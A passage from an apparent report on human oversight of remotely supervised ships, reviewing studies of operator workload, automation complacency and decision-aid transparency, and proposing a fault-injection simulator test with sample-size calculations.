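### How many ships one person can watch

An operator overseeing six ships has to divide their attention much more than the reactor crews did. Veitch and colleagues studied this with 32 participants. They varied the participants' background (navigator or gamer), the length of passive monitoring (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to respond (20 or 60 seconds) and whether a decision support system was available.

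Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, with less time, and without decision support. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall. Monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

Each participant faced two events. In the first, the automation detected a problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over. The second task is closer to discovering that a display is wrong, but participants had already experienced one emergency and had reason to expect another, unlike an operator on an ordinary night shift.

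Five factors with two values each make 32 combinations, so if the researchers used them all, each combination had one participant. Such a design is efficient for measuring the average effect of adding ships or removing the decision support, but it gives only weak evidence about what happens when an operator has three ships, 20 seconds and no support, which is the situation a designer should worry about most.

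Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, tested an early control centre at the Dutch institute MARIN with one, three and six vessels. The 13 participants each worked through four simulated scenarios, three of which included a deliberate incident. Those with three or six vessels rated their awareness lower and their workload higher than those with one. Arholm concludes that the interface did not support awareness of more than one vessel.

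The 13 participants were split into three groups of four or five, so one unusually confident person could noticeably shift a group's average. The conclusion is also limited to that first interface. A better one might support three vessels, but whoever wants to add the ships should have to show that it does.

The common figure of six ships per operator is based on little evidence. It comes from the MUNIN project. According to Arholm, the operator in that project would actively monitor each ship for five minutes, then passively monitor all six for thirty. The project did not explain how it had developed or tested this scheme, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

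Another difficulty is that several ships can need the operator at once. Suppose each ship independently needs the operator's full attention 10 per cent of the time. With three ships, two or more need it at the same moment about 3 per cent of the time. With six ships, this rises to 11 per cent, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the overlap. In practice the overlap is likely to be greater, because fog or a failed satellite can affect several ships together.

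*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a trial in which six participants supervised simulated uncrewed cargo ships with a prototype built on a complete bridge system. The results suggest that human problems, including limits of perception, can remain when a ship's bridge is copied onto land, even if every technical component is assumed to be reliable.

### Advice that is nearly always right

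Operators may also miss a problem because the automation has been right for so long that they no longer check it as carefully as they should, which psychologists call complacency. Arholm describes several studies of it. In one from 1993, participants were less likely to detect a failure when the automation was more reliable. In another, with 12 participants, ship automation failed without triggering an alarm, and only one of the participants who had received no specific training noticed.

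Knowing that an aid can fail offers limited protection against relying on it too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained participants in a flight task not to trust a decision aid completely, but they still relied on it when it failed and performed worse overall than people without the aid. Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Riley found that pilots were more prone to overreliance than students, even in a task unrelated to flying.

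The coastal ship's planner could create the same problem. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested a similar aid in a simple simulation of collision avoidance at sea. The aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and following its recommendations led to safer passing distances. On some trials, the researchers added a confidence score that reflected the trial's actual difficulty. The score did not make participants follow the aid more often or manoeuvre more safely.

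A good confidence score should make people follow the aid more often when it is probably right and less often when it is probably wrong. These changes could cancel out, so a useful score could leave overall compliance unchanged. But passing distances should then have improved, and they didn't.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, found that transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. This suggests that Porathe's alarm display would be better if it replaced the certainty score with the expected passing distance or the conditions under which the plan stops being safe.

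*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. However, some studies found no benefit, and in one case people became less accurate because they were more inclined to agree with the automation.

Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, looked for the point at which more information stops helping. Participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy while a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The main sign of complacency was accepting a wrong recommendation.

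In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the proposed alternative. Showing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But adding information that they found ambiguous made them complacent again and worsened their performance. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Showing the agent's reasoning made little difference, although ambiguous information again encouraged complacency.

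People with more information about the surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they could see. This supports giving operators in a remote operation centre an independent source such as shore radar, but operators who are readier to reject advice will sometimes reject good advice.

A test has to count missed errors and needless interventions separately, because overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 95 correct decisions. A more sceptical operator who catches four of the five errors but overrides five good recommendations makes 94. The sceptical operator scores lower but may have prevented four collisions while making five unnecessary changes of course.

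### Displays that were right

The ship and reactor experiments varied how much the automation revealed, how many vessels people watched and how much time they had. Neither these experiments nor the four-officer study by Jose and colleagues varied the age of the data. When a display is correct and current, reading it carefully is practically the same as knowing the situation.

If the display shows where a moving ship was a minute ago, even the most attentive operator will misplace the ship. Pharmer's imperfect aid comes closer to this situation, but an operator can catch bad advice by comparing it with a correct picture of the traffic, which a wrong display doesn't provide.

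Studies of delay in remote control don't test whether supervisors notice delay, because their participants steer the machine themselves. Someone moving a joystick can easily feel the machine respond late, but a supervisor who hasn't touched the controls doesn't have that clue.

Transparency could make a wrong display either safer or more dangerous. If the display clearly marks the age of its data, the operator might quickly notice that the data are out of date. But a detailed route with sensible reasons might make outdated data more convincing, much as the lack of alarms reassured FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. Only a test with faulty data could show which effect is stronger.

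### A test with faulty data

A test of whether the twin improves oversight could give two groups of operators the same ships and traffic. The first group would use the twin, with moving symbols, planned routes and age warnings. The second would use a plain chart of last reported positions, with the report times and the ships' plans listed as text. Both groups need the same sensors, including shore radar and cameras, because if only the twin's users had shore radar, the test would measure the value of the radar instead of the display.

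Each operator would supervise three ships, because Veitch and colleagues have shown that this is harder than supervising one. The first fault should come only after a long quiet period, ideally well over 30 minutes. In a 1950 experiment, people watching a clock for occasional skipped seconds became much worse at noticing them after half an hour.

The experimenter would then introduce one of three faults. Each has a harmless counterpart that should not lead to an intervention.

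| Fault | What the operator could notice | Suitable response | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's data arrive 60 seconds late, and it turns | The age of the position, or a different position on shore radar | Check the radar, then slow the ship if traffic is near | Data arrive 5 seconds late in open water |
| The ship's list lacks a fishing boat ahead | The boat on shore radar or camera | Slow down or override | A brief false echo on shore radar |
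| After approval, the ship replans to pass ahead of another vessel | The new route or its description | Override | A change within the approved limits |

Every fault in the test must leave evidence that a careful operator could find. If a fishing boat appeared on neither radar nor camera, for example, nobody could detect it, and the test couldn't show whether the display helps.

The main measure is the share of faults for which the operator intervenes suitably before a deadline. The experimenter has to set this deadline in advance, for example as the last moment at which slowing down would keep the vessels 500 metres apart. An operator may notice a fault and deliberately wait, so the experimenter should briefly interview them afterwards to establish what they knew. The experimenter should not add a "report a fault" button that doesn't exist in the real centre, because it would remind people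 to look for faults.

Tests should measure response time both from when the fault began and from when the first evidence of it appeared on screen. The first measure includes any delay before the display reveals the fault, while the second covers only the operator's response. A twin that warns when its data is old might shorten the first without changing the second.

Average response times can also mislead because they leave out operators who never respond. Suppose five of ten operators with one display respond in 20 seconds and the other five never do, while all ten operators with another display respond in 40 seconds. The first display is worse despite its shorter average. The researchers should report how many operators had responded after 20, 40 and 60 seconds, and so on.

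Operators' responses to the harmless counterparts show how often they intervene without good reason. An operator who stopped the ship at every irregularity would detect all three faults but be useless in practice. A display that raised detection from 80 to 90 per cent while doubling needless stops might not be an improvement in a busy shipping lane, where an unexpected stop can endanger the ship behind.

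It would also be worth testing the operator's awareness by asking where the ship is, how old that information is and what the ship will do next. The experimenter should ask these questions at the end of a run, because a pause during it could alert the operator. The answers should be scored against the simulated ship's true state, because scoring them against the display would give full marks to an operator who believed a display that was wrong.

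Only the first fault takes an operator by surprise, because most people will then look for more. Different operators should therefore get different faults first, and the researchers should analyse responses to those first faults separately. Responses to later faults still show how well people do when they are suspicious, for example just after a known outage.

### How many operators the test needs

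Suppose a shipping company wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of faults of a certain kind. If the true miss rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of *n* detections in a row without a miss would be

0.95ⁿ

For the claim to hold, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

The company therefore needs 59 independent detections with no misses. With 58, a group of operators that misses one fault in twenty would still have a 5.1 per cent chance of a perfect score.

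A perfect score is a demanding condition, even for a good display. If operators really miss only 1 per cent of faults, they still have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one in 59. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Faults needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 59 operators, sees one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, a display with a 5 per cent miss rate has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

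Independence is the hardest part of the requirement to meet. Ten operators who each face six faults produce 60 results, but an operator who never looks at the age of the data may miss all six. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 are worth only about 30 independent ones. Thirty detections without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is under 10 per cent, not under 5. The straightforward solution is to test 59 operators with one surprise fault each, or 177 operators to cover all three faults.

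None of the maritime experiments above that state their number of participants was this large. If all 34 of van de Merwe's navigators had each faced one surprise fault and detected it, the result would still have been consistent with a miss rate of up to 8.4 per cent. With Arholm's 13 participants, the limit would have been 21 per cent. Both studies were designed to answer other questions, which didn't need a larger sample.

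Comparing the twin with the plain chart requires a separate sample-size calculation. If operators miss 30 per cent of faults with the plain chart and 10 per cent with the twin, researchers need about 62 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the twin only reduces misses from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, they need about 435 in each group. Few centres could recruit that many licensed navigators, so a realistic first study would look for large differences and might test its method on students first to find problems.

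Even a large simulator study will probably make operators look more vigilant than they are at work. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen within a few hours. On real shifts, the ship's data may be sound for months, and the older studies of complacency suggest that reliable automation leads people to stop checking. After the study, a centre could occasionally replace part of a shift with a simulated one, without announcing which sessions contain a fault. Another operator would have to take over the real ships first, so that an order meant for the simulation couldn't reach a vessel at sea.
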